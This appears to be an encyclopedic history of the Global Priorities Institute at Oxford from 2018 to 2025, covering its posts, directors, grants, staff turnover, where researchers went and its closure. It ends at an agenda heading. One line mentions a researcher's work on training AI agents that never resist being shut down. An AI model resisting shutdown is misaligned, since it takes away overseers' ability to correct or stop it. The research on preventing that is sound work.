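# Staff and Leadership of the Global Priorities Institute, 2018 to 2025

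## The institute and the kinds of post it offered

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford that studied how to do the most good with limited resources. It opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. Most of its researchers were philosophers or economists, and a few psychologists joined later. In an account it published after closing, GPI described its mission as addressing "deeply unresolved questions crucial for people seeking to do the most good", with good judged from an impartial point of view. It also wanted academics elsewhere to take up these questions, which universities had mostly neglected.

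GPI had that second aim from the start. In December 2017, while Michelle Hutchinson was still setting up the institute, *Michelle Hutchinson hopes to shape the world by shaping the ideas of intellectuals* (Wiblin, Hutchinson and Harris, 2017) compared the plan with the history of neoliberalism, which was a fringe movement in economics in the 1940s and 1950s but a dominant school in public policy by the 1980s. The piece attributed this rise partly to heavy investment in training academics. On that model, a researcher who leaves for a job at another university and keeps working on the same problems counts as a success.

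The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) called its subject global priorities research. In its report on the academic year 2018-19, it defined this as the study of issues that arise in asking what an actor should do with a given amount of resources to do the most good. Some of these issues are philosophical, such as whether a tiny chance of an enormous benefit should outweigh a modest but certain one. Others are economic, such as how much weight to give costs and benefits that fall centuries from now.

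By the end of 2018 GPI had settled on longtermism as its main focus, roughly the view that the most cost-effective opportunities to do good lie in influencing the very far future, thousands or even millions of years from now. Every GPI researcher in 2018-19 had at least one project centrally on longtermism. They also worked with a sharper thesis, strong longtermism, which holds that in a wide class of decisions, the option that is best when judged in advance is among a fairly small set with the best expected effects on the very long run. If the thesis is true, people making such decisions can often ignore the shorter-run effects.

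GPI sat inside Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and worked closely with the Department of Economics, according to the University of Oxford's *Global Priorities Institute opens at Oxford*, a faculty notice dated 6 April 2018. Economists who joined GPI were therefore taking jobs in a philosophy faculty. To make up for this, GPI gave them associate membership of the economics department, a desk there and a mentor from the department's staff, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Vacancies* page for economists.

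### The posts

The assistant directors and senior research fellows reported to the director, who ran the institute. The first director, Hilary Greaves, was an Oxford professor of philosophy. The financier Luke Ding committed over £1 million, which secured several core academic posts, including those of Greaves and two other Oxford philosophers, William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen. A later director, the economist Eva Vivalt, came on leave from the University of Toronto and kept teaching duties there, according to Vivalt's personal website.

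Assistant directors each ran the research in one discipline. In June 2022 the Global Priorities Institute's *Our team* page listed one for economics and one for philosophy. According to the institute's *Assistant Director (Economics)* job description, from the 2023-24 hiring round, the duties were to line-manage the economists, look after budgets, help set strategy for the whole institute, deal with people outside academia, and keep publishing in prestigious journals. The salary was £52,815 to £61,198, and the contract was fixed-term, for four years with a possibility of extension.

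Research fellows did most of the research. Oxford sorts its academic staff by numbered grades, and GPI put its postdoctoral fellows on grade 7 and its senior research fellows on grade 8 or 9. Postdoctoral fellows needed a PhD, or to be close to finishing one, and senior fellows needed more research experience and a stronger publication record. GPI's *Call for Applications* for philosophers starting in September 2023 listed pay from £34,308 at the bottom of grade 7 to £58,284 at the top of grade 9. Fellows had no teaching load. They had to spend at least half their time on topics directly relevant to GPI's research agenda, its published statement of the questions it thought most worth studying.

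Senior research fellows were not offered longer terms than postdoctoral fellows. The Global Priorities Institute's early *Senior Research Fellow in Philosophy* post and its later *Senior Research Fellow in Economics* post were both for four years, the same as the postdoctoral fellowships in philosophy. In economics, applicants at either level could choose between two years and four.

GPI also expected some fellows to leave before their terms ended. On its *Vacancies* page for philosophy postdocs starting in 2022, it told candidates they could leave early, for instance to take a faculty position at another university. In the next year's call, it welcomed people who wanted only a year or two at GPI before starting a new job or returning to an old one. GPI presented the fellowship to economists as a way to strengthen their position in the academic job market.

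Predoctoral fellows had the shortest contracts. Their posts, nearly all in economics, were for people with a first degree who were considering a doctorate. The first version, the Global Priorities Institute's *Pre-doctoral Research Fellow in Economics*, offered a two-year contract. The Global Priorities Institute's *Pre-doctoral Research Fellow in Economics* (2020) let candidates choose one year or two, at a salary of £29,176 to £34,804. Fellows were to split their time about equally among assisting an Oxford economist, doing their own research on GPI's agenda, and helping to plan GPI's research and build up its economics group. The third part could include writing literature reviews or exploring whether a topic merited a paper. Successful fellows would leave for graduate school, and GPI later listed fourteen placements of its alumni, at universities including Berkeley, MIT and the London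 School of Economics.

GPI screened for interest in its mission as well as ability. Applicants on the 2020 predoctoral longlist had to answer a 20-minute recorded questionnaire about their interest in global priorities research and in effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Shortlisted applicants then wrote a research proposal of up to 1,000 words, did a short work task and had an interview. GPI used a similar sequence for fellowships.

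The staff page listed several groups of people who did not hold research jobs at GPI. The Parfit and Atkinson Scholars were Oxford students, mostly doctoral students, with GPI scholarships in philosophy (Parfit) or economics (Atkinson). GPI awarded these scholarships from 2019 to 2023 and offered none in 2024. The page also listed a Board of Advisors, which in June 2022 included the philosopher Peter Singer and an analyst from GPI's main funder, Open Philanthropy.

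Research affiliates were a larger group, and normally had a main post at another institution. In early 2025 the Global Priorities Institute's *Our team* page listed fifteen. Eleven of them were economists, such as Charles I. Jones of Stanford, while GPI's own economics team had five members. People could also become affiliates when they left the staff, and all four of the philosophy affiliates in 2025 had been on the staff in June 2022. The page is therefore a slightly unreliable record of staff, because a name can stay on it after the job has ended.

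The senior member of the operations team was the Head of Research Operations. In November 2018 the Global Priorities Institute (2018) advertised for a head who would help plan strategy, organise seminars and visits, represent GPI to the public, raise money from private donors, manage the finances and recruit more operations staff. The team had three members in June 2022 and two in early 2025.

### Growth to 2021

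GPI officially became an Oxford institute in January 2018, and its first two postdocs arrived that year. The economics side developed more slowly, which GPI attributed to its founders all being philosophers. A PhilJobs listing from December 2018, *Research Fellow or Senior Research Fellow* (2018), offered six fixed-term posts for the following autumn, open to any specialism.

In its 2018-19 report, GPI said its post-PhD research team was all philosophers. That presumably left out Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, later listed as assistant director for economics, whose study of water pumps in rural Tanzania was among GPI's working papers in November 2018. The first two full-time economics postdocs, Loren Fryxell and Benjamin Tereick, arrived in autumn 2020, as did two philosophers, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. Hiring that autumn also led to three more philosophy contracts, starting between August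 2021 and January 2022.

GPI relied on its summer visitor programme and its workshops to find new staff. Each summer, the programme brought in early-career researchers to work on a project with a member of GPI's staff and present it at a conference. It had 14 participants in 2019 and 26 in 2021, when it was held online. In its update for 2021, GPI acknowledged a "heavy preponderance of white males" in its fields and among its own people. It set targets for the share of women at its workshops and among its visitors, and met most of them.

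By late 2021 GPI had 15 full-time researchers. That figure probably includes everyone from the director to the predoctoral fellows, since the June 2022 staff page lists 16 people in those roles, one of whom had started only that January. The early 2025 page also lists 16. GPI told applicants in 2020, and again in the 2023-24 round, that it planned to increase its economics capacity significantly, but the economics research team had five members in both June 2022 and early 2025.

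The June 2022 list also allows a rough estimate of the turnover that expiring contracts alone would cause. Seven of the 16 researchers were postdoctoral fellows and three were predoctoral fellows. If every postdoc had a four-year term, every predoc had a one- or two-year term, and GPI extended nobody, an average of three to five people would leave each year without any early resignations. A handful of departures in one year is therefore weak evidence that something had gone wrong.

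### Who paid for the posts

GPI depended on gifts and grants. By late 2019 it had received £2.5 million from Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and £3 million from other private donors. The private gifts included Ding's commitment and £1 million from the investor Shamil Chandaria for the institute's long-term stability.

The first Open Philanthropy grant, in February 2018, was mainly for staff. Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute* page lists £2,410,953 over five years, which seems to include a supplement from August 2019. GPI planned to hire three early-career research fellows without tenure, in philosophy or economics, and two operations staff. Five years gave it just enough time to recruit someone and see out a four-year contract. The grant was also meant to pay for a bigger office for the new staff, visiting researchers and seminars.

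A second grant, of $3,298,715, followed in April 2020. The date comes from the *Global Priorities Institute* entry of Good Ventures, a foundation that lists the same awards as Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy said the grant was for hiring additional early-career fellows, again without tenure. GPI had this money available when it took on its four new postdocs that autumn.

The third grant, in June 2021, was for £2,391,333 over four years, and Open Philanthropy described it as part of its work to grow the community of people studying humanity's long-run future. Later grants were shorter or had no published term. The fourth was for £2,005,206. Open Philanthropy gives its term as two years, and Good Ventures dates it to August 2022.

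In 2023 the stated purpose of the grants changed from general support to operational costs, a description that does not specify how much went on researchers' salaries. Good Ventures records £2,065,000 in February 2023, which reached GPI through a charity, the Effective Ventures Foundation. Good Ventures dates two further grants, totalling £2,395,000, to October 2023. Open Philanthropy sent that money through both the charity and the university.

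These awards total about $17.6 million at the exchange rates Open Philanthropy used. None was an endowment, so GPI had to keep raising money to keep offering contracts. Counting from the award date, the four-year grant of 2021 would have run until about June 2025. When the institute closed in July 2025, the October 2023 award was still the most recent one for GPI on Open Philanthropy's list.

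## Directors and operations managers, 2017 to 2025

GPI had two directors, the philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Eva Vivalt. After each left, an assistant director took over temporarily.

| Period | Who led GPI | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2022 | Hilary Greaves | Director |
| 2022 to early 2023 | Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan | Acting Director |
| Early 2023 to late 2024 | Eva Vivalt | Director |
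| From late 2024 | Adam Bales | Acting Director, according to Vivalt |

### Hilary Greaves

Greaves became director before GPI formally existed. Michelle Hutchinson told Wiblin and colleagues that the research staff in December 2017 consisted of Greaves and William MacAskill, with Andreas Mogensen due to join in January. A couple of economists also came to workshops as research associates. Hutchinson hoped to add two or three researchers a year. Starting from three people, GPI would have had 11 to 15 by the end of 2021, and it did reach 15.

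Greaves supervised at least some of the philosophers directly. In a PhilJobs advertisement, *Senior Research Fellow*, GPI told applicants for three posts starting in September 2022 that they would work under her. GPI presumably didn't expect to change directors that year when it wrote the advertisement. The archived staff page of 23 June 2022 still lists Greaves as director, but she stepped down before the end of the year.

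*Hilary Greaves' home page* gives the dates of her directorship but no reason for her leaving it. Greaves remained a professor of philosophy at Oxford and was also a visiting professor at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm in 2022-23. In May 2023 she was working on artificial intelligence and on whether every plausible moral theory must include something close to a theory of what is good.

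Greaves remained involved with GPI, which in early 2025 listed her both as a member of its Board of Advisors and as a research affiliate with posts at Oxford and the Stockholm institute. She also finished a project from her time as director, the collection *Essays on Longtermism*, which she edited with two former GPI postdocs, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. By late 2021 the editors had commitments for 33 chapters, 29 from authors outside GPI. Oxford University Press published the book in 2025. An undated Rutgers biography, *Hilary Greaves*, describes her as GPI's former director and gives global prioritisation as her main research focus.

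### The interim and Eva Vivalt

Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, an economist, led GPI between the two directors. He had been its assistant director for economics since 2018, and by his own account was acting director from 2022 to 2023. He then joined GPI's main funder, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy at the time. According to Coefficient Giving's *Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan*, he started there in 2022, so he may have held both jobs for a while, or one of the dates may be slightly off. He first led research on cause prioritisation, the comparison of problems a funder could spend money on, with a focus on global health and wellbeing. He is now the grantmaker's program director for technical AI safety.

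Vivalt appears to have started in the first half of 2023, probably early in the year, based on O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's dates and two of her own statements. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, she said that GPI would refresh its research agenda "over the summer", and in late 2024 she wrote that she had arrived almost two years earlier. If so, the interim lasted less than a year.

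Vivalt, GPI's second director, was already one of its research affiliates in June 2022. She was an economist who had studied how far the results of development programmes carry over from one place to another, and she especially wanted to strengthen GPI's work in economics. She seems to have planned to stay longer than she did, since she told readers to expect "a very busy few years".

Vivalt announced her resignation in late 2024 while replying to a question on an online forum. She said that she was leaving for personal reasons and that Adam Bales would be acting director. Her later biography lists her at the University of Toronto, from which she had been on leave. She is also affiliated with the Schwartz Reisman Institute and the Forward Society Lab there.

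Bales's title is harder to establish. The early 2025 staff page lists no director or acting director, and it lists Bales first in the leadership team as Assistant Director (Philosophy). GPI may not have updated his entry, or he may have run the institute without a formal change of post. The second explanation would fit Vivalt's phrase "in the interim", which suggests that GPI expected to appoint someone else. Either way, Vivalt's statement is better evidence of who took over than a staff page that may have been out of date, because she was the director at the time and had little reason to misstate who was replacing her.

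Bales joined as a postdoctoral fellow in October 2021 and still had that title in June 2022. He was in charge about two and a half years later.

### Assistant directors and the advisory board

As assistant director, O'Keeffe-O'Donovan looked after the economists. The Global Priorities Institute said in its 2020 advertisement for predoctoral fellows that they would report to him. For most of his time in the role, until 2021, he also held a research fellowship at Nuffield College, Oxford.

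GPI had trouble keeping an economist in this role after he left. It advertised the job in the 2023-24 hiring round, but the early 2025 staff page lists nobody in it. GPI may have failed to fill the post, or someone may have held it briefly. Vivalt had also left, so GPI no longer had a senior economist on its staff. Its remaining economics team was two postdocs and three predocs, though more experienced economists were still affiliated with GPI.

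Christian Tarsney was assistant director on the philosophy side in June 2022, and Bales had succeeded him by early 2025. Tarsney stayed on GPI's list as a research affiliate.

Mogensen had the title Director for External Academic Engagement (Philosophy) in both years, a post under the head of the institute. GPI used "external academic engagement" to mean its work with researchers at other universities, such as hosting senior visitors and commissioning papers. In its update for 2021, GPI reported three online workshops in seven months, which drew 118 philosophers and 61 economists from outside. It also hosted four senior visitors remotely in each discipline. Five of the eight were collaborating with GPI's researchers or pursuing their own projects that closely fitted its agenda.

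In June 2022, MacAskill was both a senior research fellow and chair of the advisory board. The Global Priorities Institute listed him as chair at the top of its staff page, beside Greaves and above the assistant directors. By early 2025, it listed him there only as a senior research fellow and did not list a chair.

The board also shrank, from ten members besides the chair in June 2022 to seven in early 2025. Four people had left: an adviser from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good; Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, GPI's main funder; the owner of Iris Advising; and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. Greaves was the only new member. All seven members were now academics, so the board no longer included anyone from Open Philanthropy or an effective altruism organisation. GPI did not explain the changes on the page, and they may simply reflect terms ending.

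Of the six people at the top of the staff page in June 2022, only Mogensen and Sven Herrmann, the head of research operations, held the same positions in early 2025.

### Operations

Hutchinson did much of the work of setting up GPI. She had a doctorate in applied ethics from Oxford, on prioritisation and global health, and had been executive director of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective charities. At the end of 2017 she was GPI's director of operations. She was recruiting its first research fellows and preparing for it to become independent of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an older Oxford institute it had been working closely with.

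GPI's place in the philosophy faculty made it harder to hire economists, and she worried that other academics would see GPI as "philosophy plus". To avoid this, she wanted GPI to concentrate on philosophy and economics before adding other fields, although she named psychology as an obvious later candidate.

Hutchinson also thought that academia undervalued jobs like hers. She told Wiblin and colleagues that research assistants and project managers have low status in universities, so these jobs often fail to attract good candidates, and a capable person who takes one can make a large difference.

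She was due to take maternity leave from March to September 2018, and GPI was looking for someone to cover for her. In November 2018, GPI advertised for a Head of Research Operations. The new post may have replaced hers, although GPI was also growing and could have wanted a second senior manager.

Herrmann was in the post by June 2022 and was still there in early 2025, after two changes of director. The 2022 staff page listed him in the leadership team with the assistant directors, while the 2025 page listed him under operations. His only colleague there was the operations assistant, Christian Panzer, who had also been on the team in 2022. Jessica Bassett, the operations coordinator in 2022, was no longer listed.

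GPI also had a Research Manager, who resigned in 2021. GPI did not name this person or give a reason for the resignation. Earlier that year, it had started a project to find better ways of measuring its progress. It knew roughly what it wanted to achieve over fifty years, and its nearer goals were to publish in prestigious journals and to get other academics working on its questions. But it had no agreed numerical measures of either, and relied on crude ones such as the number of papers published, which ignored how good or important each paper was and whether anyone used it. The Research Manager's departure left GPI with too few people to continue the project, so it put the work on hold until it could hire a successor.

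The staff pages from June 2022 and early 2025 list no Research Manager. GPI could have filled the post in between, or given the work to someone with another title. If GPI finished the new measures, it did not use them in *History of GPI*, the account it published after closing. That account includes a long list of publications, a count of 20 academic workshops and the universities where GPI's predoctoral fellows went next. It gives no figures for citations or for influence on philanthropy, two of the things the project was meant to capture.

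### Money and the closure

The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025 without giving a reason. It said that a community of interested researchers would continue many lines of its work, and it invited readers to sign up for news of any later projects. Neither Oxford nor the funders appear to have published an explanation.

Months earlier, in late 2024, after GPI published a new research agenda, a forum commenter had asked how it could take on more subjects with what looked like a shrinking budget. The commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had listed no grants to GPI for a year, after a run of large ones, and that GPI had not run its Global Priorities Fellowship, a programme for doctoral students, in 2024. The commenter also had the impression that GPI had paused hiring postdocs.

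Vivalt replied to the commenter in the message announcing her resignation. She agreed that the funding environment was "not as free as it was previously" and said this called for some different decisions at the margin. But she called the commenter's account misleading because Open Philanthropy was not the only funder, a grant could pay for activities many years ahead, and the dates on Open Philanthropy's website did not match when GPI had applied for the money or received it.

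Vivalt said GPI had skipped the fellowship for other reasons. The programme took up a lot of researchers' time, all at one point in the year. GPI had also found that the few best participants accounted for much more of the benefit than the average participant. Because economics doctoral students often take six years to finish, GPI could run the programme less often, select more strictly and still reach most of the people it wanted. She described the money saved as a side benefit. The commenter corrected the original post and apologised.

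Vivalt's reply deserves weight because, unlike the commenter, she knew the accounts. It is a good answer to the argument from gaps in the list of grants. But she didn't address the supposed pause in postdoc hiring, and she said she would not correct every inaccuracy. She was also worried about gossip, which gave her a reason to sound reassuring. She wrote the reply at least seven months before GPI closed. Money could have become much tighter in that time, or GPI could have closed for a reason unrelated to money.

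When the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) advertised a four-year assistant directorship, it was probably not yet planning to close in 2025, because the contract would have run until about 2028. Vivalt's description of Bales as an interim leader suggests that GPI still had no plan to close in late 2024. If so, GPI or the university decided on the closure within the institute's last eight months or so, when it had no permanent director. The lack of a director could have made it harder to raise money or to argue for GPI's survival within Oxford. It is equally possible that nobody looked for a new director because the institute's future was already in doubt.

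Another possible explanation is trouble with the Faculty of Philosophy, because FHI belonged to the same faculty and closed on 16 April 2024. FHI said in a statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, that the faculty had frozen FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and had decided in late 2023 not to renew its remaining staff's contracts. The two institutes had shared a building, Trajan House, since GPI moved there in 2021.

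But the faculty did not treat GPI the way it treated FHI in those years. GPI was still taking on postdocs in 2021 and advertising a senior post in 2023-24. It could also raise money, and Open Philanthropy sent part of its October 2023 support for GPI through the university. The faculty might have changed its attitude to GPI later, but FHI's closure is not evidence that it did.

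## Which researchers left and where they went

The Global Priorities Institute listed 16 in-house researchers in both June 2022 and early 2025. Seven people appear on both lists, while nine had left and nine had joined by early 2025. These counts include everyone from the director to the predoctoral fellows, but not operations staff, scholars or affiliates. MacAskill had two entries in 2022 and is counted once.

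| Field | June 2022 | Left | Stayed | New | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 10 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Economics | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Psychology | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 16 |

The philosophers who stayed were Bales, MacAskill, Mogensen, Teruji Thomas, Hayden Wilkinson and Timothy Williamson. Greaves, Tarsney, Thorstad and Barrett left. In economics, only the postdoc Loren Fryxell stayed. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and the other postdoc, Benjamin Tereick, left, and so did all three predoctoral fellows: Gustav Alexandrie, Luis Mota Freitas and Charlotte Siegmann.

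The economists left at a much higher rate than the philosophers, and much of the gap comes from the kind of contract they had. Predoctoral fellows got two years at most, so all three would normally have left by mid-2024. Of the other three economists, one stayed, compared with six in ten philosophers. If Tereick had also stayed, the economists would have had the higher retention rate.

Start dates explain most of the other departures. On four-year terms, the four postdocs who arrived in autumn 2020 (Barrett, Fryxell, Tereick and Thorstad) would have finished by autumn 2024, and Tarsney, who started in September 2018, would have finished in September 2022. Including the predoctoral fellows, eight people had contracts that would have run out before early 2025 unless GPI extended them. By then, all of them except Fryxell had left. Wilkinson, Bales and Williamson had started between August 2021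 and January 2022, so they still had time left on their contracts. Contract dates don't obviously explain the departures of Greaves, the director, and O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, one of the assistant directors.

Of the researchers who left, all four philosophers were research affiliates by early 2025, and none of the five economists were. The difference probably reflects their next jobs more than their feelings about GPI. Three of the economists had been predoctoral fellows, whom GPI expected to go to graduate school, and the other two had joined GPI's main funder. The philosophers had university posts and could easily keep a research affiliation.

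### People missing from both lists

Comparing two dates misses anyone who came and went between them. Vivalt is the clearest case: she was an affiliate in June 2022, then became director, and had left by early 2025. The Global Priorities Institute put asterisks beside the names of its own staff in the publication list that accompanied its closing account, which helps to identify others. The marked names include Patrick Butlin, Mattie Toma, and Campos-Martins and Wang, who wrote economics papers. None of these four was among the in-house researchers at either date.

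By early 2025, Toma was an assistant professor at Warwick Business School and a GPI affiliate. Butlin, a philosopher of mind, had earlier worked at FHI. GESDA's *Patrick Butlin* (2025), a profile from a Geneva foundation for science and diplomacy, describes him as a researcher at GPI, but GPI's staff page does not list him. He may have joined after GPI last updated the page, or GPI may have left him off it.

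The asterisks are not completely reliable, since the economist Julian Jamison has one even though GPI listed him as an affiliate at both dates. Still, Vivalt, Toma, Campos-Martins and Wang all worked on the economics side, so turnover there was probably higher than the table suggests.

Elliott Thornley, one of the newcomers in the table, was already a Parfit Scholar in June 2022. By early 2025 he was a postdoc, the only one of the five scholars from 2022 to have joined the research staff.

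### Departures before the closure

The next table lists the four researchers below director level whose departures are not covered above, followed by the more senior people still at GPI in early 2025. "From" means the exact end date is uncertain, though GPI closed in July 2025.

| Researcher | Role at GPI | Dates at GPI | Later post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian Tarsney | Research fellow, then assistant director | September 2018 to September 2022 | University of Texas at Austin, then assistant professor at Toronto |
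| David Thorstad | Postdoctoral fellow | July 2020 to August 2023 | Assistant professor, Vanderbilt |
| Jacob Barrett | Postdoctoral fellow, then senior research fellow | 2020 to August 2023 | Assistant professor, Vanderbilt |
| Benjamin Tereick | Postdoctoral fellow, economics | Autumn 2020 to 2023 | Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving |
| Andreas Mogensen | Senior research fellow and director for external academic engagement | From 2018 or 2019 | Senior research fellow, Oxford |
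| Teruji Thomas | Senior research fellow | From about 2018 | Senior research fellow, Oxford |
| Brad Saad | Senior research fellow | In post by early 2025 | Senior research fellow, Oxford |
| Lucius Caviola | Senior research fellow, psychology | 2023 to 2025 | Assistant professor, Cambridge |
| Elliott Thornley | Postdoctoral fellow | From 2023 | Postdoctoral associate, MIT |
| William MacAskill | Senior research fellow | From 2017 | Not established |
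| Adam Bales | Postdoctoral fellow, then assistant director | From October 2021 | Not established |
| Hayden Wilkinson | Postdoctoral fellow | From August 2021 | Not established |
| Timothy Williamson | Postdoctoral fellow | From January 2022 | Not established |
| Tomi Francis | Postdoctoral fellow | In post by early 2025 | Not established |
| Loren Fryxell | Postdoctoral fellow, economics | From autumn 2020 | Not established |

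Tarsney joined in GPI's first year, stayed for exactly four years, and spent more than half of that time in management (Tarsney 2025). He was acting assistant director for philosophy from January 2020 to December 2021, and then acting director until April 2022, covering for parental leave. GPI therefore had an acting director before Greaves stepped down. Tarsney became assistant director in his own right in May 2022 and left that September.

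Christian Tarsney went to the Population Wellbeing Initiative at the University of Texas at Austin as a senior research fellow. Two of GPI's economics affiliates, Dean Spears and Kevin Kuruc, were also at that university by early 2025, and Tarsney has since written several papers with Spears. In August 2025 he became an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, where Vivalt also works. The University of Toronto's *Christian Tarsney* and his CV both list Groningen, GPI and Texas as his three earlier employers.

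He stayed involved in GPI's work after leaving. In 2022-23 he was an outside member of a committee choosing postdoctoral fellows at Oxford, presumably for GPI, since it was hiring philosophers that year. He also kept writing with people who were still there, including Thomas and MacAskill on a 2024 survey article about moral decisions under uncertainty.

Three of the four postdocs who joined in autumn 2020 left in August 2023. Two of them went to American university posts, which commonly start in August, and all three were about a year from the end of a four-year term. This could explain the timing without any reaction to events at GPI, where Vivalt had taken over earlier that year.

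Thorstad first came to GPI as a visiting fellow in the summer of 2019, a year before finishing his PhD at Harvard, so he may be one of the people GPI recruited through its summer visits. He gives his start date as July 2020, while GPI gives it as autumn. He returned to Oxford in the summer term of 2026 as a visiting fellow at the Institute for Ethics in AI.

Barrett joined GPI after a PhD at Arizona and was the team's specialist in political philosophy. By his own account, he became a senior research fellow in 2021, though GPI still listed him as a postdoctoral fellow in June 2022. He also held an unpaid fellowship in politics at Nuffield College, Oxford. Vanderbilt University's *Faculty* page still listed both him and Thorstad as assistant professors in August 2026. Barrett also has a secondary appointment there in political science.

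Tereick was the only one of the three to leave academia. According to Open Philanthropy, he joined its staff in August 2023 to look for ways to grow the forecasting community and to improve the grantmaker's own forecasts. He had done similar work at GPI, where he studied how to reward and combine forecasts about the distant future and about catastrophes. Coefficient Giving's *Benjamin Tereick* says that he has led its Forecasting Fund since 2023. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan had already gone to the same grantmaker. Two of the three economists above predoctoral level on the June 2022 staff list therefore went to work for GPI's main funder. The third, Fryxell, was still at GPI in early 2025.

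### After July 2025

Mogensen, Saad and Thomas stayed at Oxford after the closure and were still senior research fellows in June 2026, according to the Faculty of Philosophy's *Departmental Lecturers and Postdoctoral Researchers*. The faculty lists no institute or project beside their names, although it does for the fellows of the Institute for Ethics in AI, so it is unclear who now pays for their posts, or for how long.

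Mogensen and Thomas both had long histories at Oxford. *Andreas Mogensen*, from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, lists him as an associate professor at the university from 2015 to 2021 and dates his GPI appointment to 2019. Hutchinson had expected him to join in January 2018, so he may have started under another arrangement. 80,000 Hours introduced him simply as a senior researcher at Oxford when he appeared on its podcast in December 2025.

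Thomas was a mathematician with a PhD from Chicago before he retrained in philosophy at Oxford. He has been a senior research fellow since 2018, according to the Oxford Faculty of Philosophy's page *Teruji Thomas*. If he began on GPI's usual four-year term, Oxford must have extended it at least once. In a December 2025 version of his website, he still described himself as a senior research fellow and mentioned a graduate class he had taught with Greaves that spring.

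Saad works mostly on digital minds, meaning possible AI systems that would matter morally for their own sake. He started on the subject in 2020, during a remote summer fellowship at FHI. In his newsletter, *Meditations on Digital Minds*, he credits the research communities of GPI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy, with supporting this work, but he does not say when he was at either.

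Caviola, an experimental psychologist, came to GPI in 2023 from a postdoc at Harvard and moved to Cambridge in 2025. Caviola is now an assistant professor in the social science of AI at the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity. By June 2026 Caviola was directing a group there called Cambridge Digital Minds and running a master's course on the ethics of AI.

Thornley finished his Oxford doctorate in 2022 and spent part of 2023 as a philosophy fellow at the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, before returning to GPI as a postdoc, according to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. In August 2026, the Future of Life Institute's profile page, *Elliott Thornley*, listed him as a postdoctoral associate at MIT, though this is weaker evidence than a page from MIT itself would be. He works on how to train AI agents that never resist being shut down.

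MacAskill was not on the Oxford faculty's June 2026 list of lecturers and postdoctoral researchers, though he could still have had another kind of connection to Oxford. That month he and Thornley published an article, *Risk-Averse AIs*, through Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought's *Elliott Thornley* page records the article, but co-writing it does not show that MacAskill worked there, since Thornley also co-wrote it and had a post at MIT.

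Bales, Wilkinson, Williamson and Francis were not on the faculty's list either. In April 2025, some months after Vivalt had named Bales acting director, Reuben College's *Adam Bales* still described him as GPI's assistant director for philosophy and a senior research fellow, as well as a fellow of the college. Where the four philosophers and Fryxell went next is not established.

The faculty seems to have kept some of GPI's senior philosophers but none of its postdocs. Wilkinson and Williamson would probably have left soon anyway. A four-year contract would have ended in August 2025 for Wilkinson, a month after GPI closed, and in January 2026 for Williamson. Caviola and Thornley probably lost more time to the closure, because a four-year term starting in 2023 would have lasted until 2027. Both found other academic posts.

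### Predoctoral fellows and Philip Trammell

GPI listed 14 graduate-school places for its former predocs but did not say who took which place. Nine were in the United States, with two at Chicago and one each at Berkeley, Stanford, Northwestern, Georgetown, Columbia, MIT's business school and another part of MIT. The other five were in Europe, with two at the London School of Economics and one each at Oxford, Toulouse and Zurich.

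Only six economics predocs appear on the two staff pages, three on each. If each placement was for a different person, at least eight others were at GPI at other times, so comparing the two pages leaves out more than half of the predocs.

GPI also did not say how many predocs it had employed, so the exact success rate is unknown. If it employed about three at a time for six years, on contracts of one or two years, it would have had between nine and 18 in total, and 14 placements would mean that most went on to graduate school. These are strong universities, but GPI was choosing among people who already wanted to do a doctorate, and some would surely have got in without working there.

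GPI's page in June 2022 listed Philip Trammell, an economist, as both an Atkinson Scholar and a research affiliate. He was not on the research staff in the ordinary sense, but GPI's update for 2021 grouped his paper on the timing of philanthropic spending with those of its own researchers and counted papers by external authors separately. The publication list from 2025 marks him as an affiliate throughout. By early 2025 he was at Stanford and still a GPI affiliate. It is not established whether he has moved since then.

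### Universities, funders and nonprofits

Excluding predocs, 18 researchers were at GPI on at least one of the two dates. Nine are known to have kept university posts or moved to new ones. Greaves, Mogensen, Saad and Thomas stayed at Oxford, while Barrett, Caviola, Tarsney, Thorstad and Thornley moved to other universities. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and Tereick went to the same grantmaker. The other seven, whose later posts are not established, are Bales, Francis, Fryxell, MacAskill, Wilkinson, Williamson and the economics postdoc Alexis Ghersengorin.

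None of the 11 researchers whose destinations are known went to a company or took a main post at an AI or longtermist nonprofit. This may be partly because academics are easier to trace, since universities publish staff lists and companies mostly don't. But even if the other seven all joined AI companies or nonprofits, half of the 18 still went to a university or stayed at one.

Tarsney and three other former GPI researchers now have assistant professorships at Toronto, Vanderbilt and Cambridge, where they can teach students as well as publish. These moves fit what GPI's founders wanted, provided the people who left kept working on the same kinds of question. Tarsney did, and he has a contract with Cambridge University Press for a short book called *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, a title close to GPI's original concerns.

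Open Philanthropy also kept funding some of this work after people had left. In September 2024, two years after Tarsney left, it gave him $278,562 for research and professional development in the philosophy of AI. A month later it gave $885,000 to a project on AI agency and decision-making that he was leading with Brad Knox. Both grants were for two years.

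## How staff changes affected the research agenda

In late 2024, Vivalt said that GPI's latest research agenda was "naturally driven by the hires we already made". This fits psychology and digital minds well, since most of GPI's papers in those areas came from people who joined after June 2022, but it fits AI risk less well because that research came mostly from people who were already there.

### From one agenda to three

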